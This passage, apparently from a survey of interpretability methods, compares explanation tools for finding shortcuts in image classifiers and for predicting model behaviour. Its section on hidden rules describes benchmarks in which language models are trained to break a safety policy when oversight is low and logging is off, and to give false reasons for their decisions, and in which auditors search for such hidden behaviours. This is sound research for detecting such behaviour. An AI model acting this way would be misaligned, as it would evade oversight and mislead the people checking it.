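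They added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned this signal as a shortcut, they added it to images that the network did not assign to the class and counted how many answers changed to that class. They called the network spurious if more than 85% changed, and normal if fewer than 10% changed for every signal and class.

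They tested heat maps, a concept method called TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on an answer. None of these is a picture of a unit, a semantic graph or a surrogate. TCAV is the closest because, like the Visual Concept Connectome, it represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, although TCAV's user has to supply the concepts.

The heat maps often marked the tag when it was present, even for networks that ignored it. The researchers scored how closely each map matched the tag's true location, with 1 for a perfect match. For hand X-rays, maps made from the plain gradient scored 0.65 for the spurious network and 0.56 for the normal one. For dogs, the normal network scored slightly higher, with 0.76 compared to 0.71. So a user who saw a bright tag in one of these maps could not conclude that the network relied on it.

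In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of them knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
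| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. People with a heat map or TCAV did rate the spurious network 3, one point lower than the normal one, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant had doubts and did not reject the network. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some of them may be effective.

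Once someone suspects a tag, the experimenters' own check gives better evidence than any of these explanations. They only have to add the tag to other images and count how many answers change. For unknown shortcuts, an explanation is therefore mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

### Concept graphs on Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues built their transcoder graphs partly to supply such suggestions. They describe their automatic search for shortcuts, which needs no labels, as the first attempt to find spurious correlations without knowledge of the subject. They demonstrate it only on freight cars and hummingbirds, and do not report how many shortcuts it misses or how many harmless concepts it flags.

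The more detailed test tries to remove a known shortcut. It uses Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier trained on CLIP's features correctly classified 98% of land birds on land but only 48% of water birds on land, so it evidently relied on the background.

To correct this, the researchers made one graph from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They reasoned that features in both graphs describe birds and features in only one describe the background, and they fixed these background features at their average activations. For example, if the water graph contains "bill", "feathers" and "waves", and the land graph contains "bill", "feathers" and "trees", the method would fix "waves" and "trees" and leave the other features unchanged.

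| Correction | Land birds on land | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Transcoder graphs | 95% | 71% |

SpLiCE removes hand-picked concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" from the last layer. Chen and colleagues' method beat SpLiCE by 11 percentage points on water birds on land, which they report as an "11.0%" gain. The gain measures how well the graphs help remove a shortcut, not how well they find one. Neutralising random active features made accuracy much worse, so the graphs selected useful ones.

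The method still needs someone to suspect the background and sort the training images by it. Also, if nearly all the birds in front of water in this collection are water birds, "webbed feet" may appear only in the water graph, and the method would wrongly treat it as background. The results cover two of the four combinations of bird and background, so they do not show how the correction affects water birds on water.

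Żukowska and colleagues also start from a known fault when they use circuits to protect CLIP from misleading text in images. They compare activations on images with and without the text to find the direction in which the text pushes each component, then remove the part of the activation that lies in that direction. For both kinds of graph, there is stronger evidence that they help people repair known faults than that they help people find new ones.

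### Predicting what the network will answer

People who understand a network should be able to predict its answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates and two small networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used records of people's circumstances to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

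The students first studied 16 examples with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. This design avoids two common mistakes. Students never saw explanations of the test inputs, because a LIME explanation includes the network's predicted probability, which would give the answer away. The test also balanced inputs the network got right with inputs it got wrong, so students could not succeed just by knowing the correct answer. In a second test, the students predicted how the network would respond to an edited version of an input.

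Two of the methods were surrogates: LIME and Anchor, which finds a rule that almost guarantees the network's answer near a given input. Averaged over both tests, the changes in the students' accuracy were:

| Surrogate | Income records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (all methods) | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Change with LIME | +11.3 points | +1.0 points |
| Change with Anchor | +5.0 points | +1.7 points |

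Only LIME's gain on income records was statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. The study tested five methods on two kinds of data, making ten comparisons. If none of the methods helped and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one appearing to help at the 5% level. LIME's p-value of 0.014 is below 0.05, but it is not strong evidence after ten comparisons. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped with edited inputs.

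In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with 1,150 people and six kinds of heat map. Participants studied examples in three short sessions and then predicted the network's answers to new photographs without seeing any explanations. Those who had studied with explanations and those who had studied without them were in separate groups, unlike Ribeiro's students.

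On a version of the husky and wolf task, heat maps from Grad-CAM helped most. By the last session, people who had studied them predicted 84% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 63% for people who had studied no explanations. On a task with two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart, people who had studied the most helpful explanations predicted 86% correctly, compared with 79% for those who had studied none. But no method helped people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

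Colin and colleagues think heat maps failed on the fox task because they show which regions the network uses but not what it detects there. As evidence, they found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A picture of the relevant units might show what the network detects, but the study did not test one. It also found that standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted which heat maps would help people. On the first two tasks, some of the least useful maps had the best scores.

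### Hidden rules in language models

Newer benchmarks often replace the human participants with language models, which makes it practical to test many tools. Of these, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing families. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B trained to make yes-or-no decisions by following a hidden decision tree. Each decision depends on one to four of ten fields. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

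A second language model receives ten of the copy's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and writes down its guess at the rule. A third applies this rule to new cases. The score is the share of the copy's decisions that the rule predicts correctly.

The benchmark also controls what the copies reveal about themselves. Some give the true reason for their decisions, some have had no training in giving reasons, and some confidently give a false reason that involves none of the right fields. This matters because a tool can seem useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy any tool can add for an ideal predictor:

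gain ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the copy's decision beyond the ten examples, the copy's explanation and the new case. For scale, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can therefore raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

Asking the copies for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool when those reasons were true. When the copies gave false reasons or none, tools that use gradients to score each field's effect on the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing with transcoders gave no reliable benefit. The researchers' analysis suggests that the gradient scores depended on which fields mattered to the decision, while the other tools' output mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input.

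This is the most direct evidence against using attribution graphs to predict behaviour, but it may underestimate them. The transcoders came from an existing collection made for ordinary Gemma models, so they were not trained on the planted rules, and any computation they missed would have gone into the error nodes. The benchmark also includes a kind of surrogate, a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues use it only for calibration, because it has the unfair advantage of assuming that the hidden rule is a tree. The benchmark has no optimised pictures, so it covers only two of the families.

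*AuditBench* (2026) sets a less structured task, in which an AI agent investigates a language model to find a hidden behaviour. The agent was most successful with tools that only let it question the model. Tools that read the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models but made little difference for another. Sparse autoencoders helped little for any group.

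### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It might seem possible to rank the families by comparing these percentages. However, a score of 50% with eight options is very different from 50% with two. One can correct for guessing by calculating the share of answers that people must have known:

known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for guessing, a score of 50% on Casper's task means that people knew 43% of the answers, and 84% on Colin's husky task means they knew 68%. But people with no explanation already scored 63% on the husky task, which corresponds to knowing 26%. Casper and colleagues had no group without pictures, so the starting point for their task is unknown. The tasks also differ in a more important way that no correction can remove, because Casper's participants had to identify an unseen trigger, while Colin's had to predict the network's answers for ordinary photographs.

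Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on the simple rules they planted is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures tools by how much they help an AI agent predict a model's behaviour, is more cautious. It notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the fault into the model, and that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Failures may not carry over either. Brief extra training might store a rule in a form that a tool cannot detect, even if the tool can detect habits from the original training.

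A fair comparison would use one image classifier with several shortcuts, some planted and some natural. Separate groups of people would receive pictures, a concept graph, a surrogate or no explanation, and would answer the same questions after the same study time. Colin and colleagues designed their procedure to work with pictures and concepts as well as heat maps, so the main obstacle is probably the work of preparing good explanations of each kind.

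### Choosing a method

Until such a study exists, the choice depends mostly on what the user can access and wants to know. Someone who can only query a network has to use a surrogate or alter inputs directly. Someone with the weights can also visualise components or build a semantic graph. The table uses "semi-local", Wan and colleagues' term for an explanation that covers a whole class of images. Its estimates of the resources needed are rough and come from the studies described so far.

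| | Component visualisation | Semantic graph | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights for optimised pictures; activations for finding real photographs | Weights and activations | Usually only outputs |
| Cost | About 1,000 to 2,500 optimisation steps per picture, plus time to interpret it | From 15 minutes for a small graph of one class to hundreds of hours to train a transcoder | Thousands of network runs for a LIME explanation; a small tree is cheap once the network has labelled the data |
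| Scope | One component, across all inputs | Local for one input, semi-local for one class, or global | Local for LIME and KernelSHAP; global for a tree fitted to the whole task |
| Question it answers | What makes this unit respond most strongly? | Which parts or concepts has the network learned, and how are they related? | Which features of the input predict the output? |
| Check before relying on it | Test the suspected feature on new images, including near misses, then switch the unit off to see whether the output changes | Change the important nodes and edges in the original network and compare the effects with the graph's predictions | Measure fidelity on new, realistic inputs for each group of interest, and repeat local explanations with different samples and settings |
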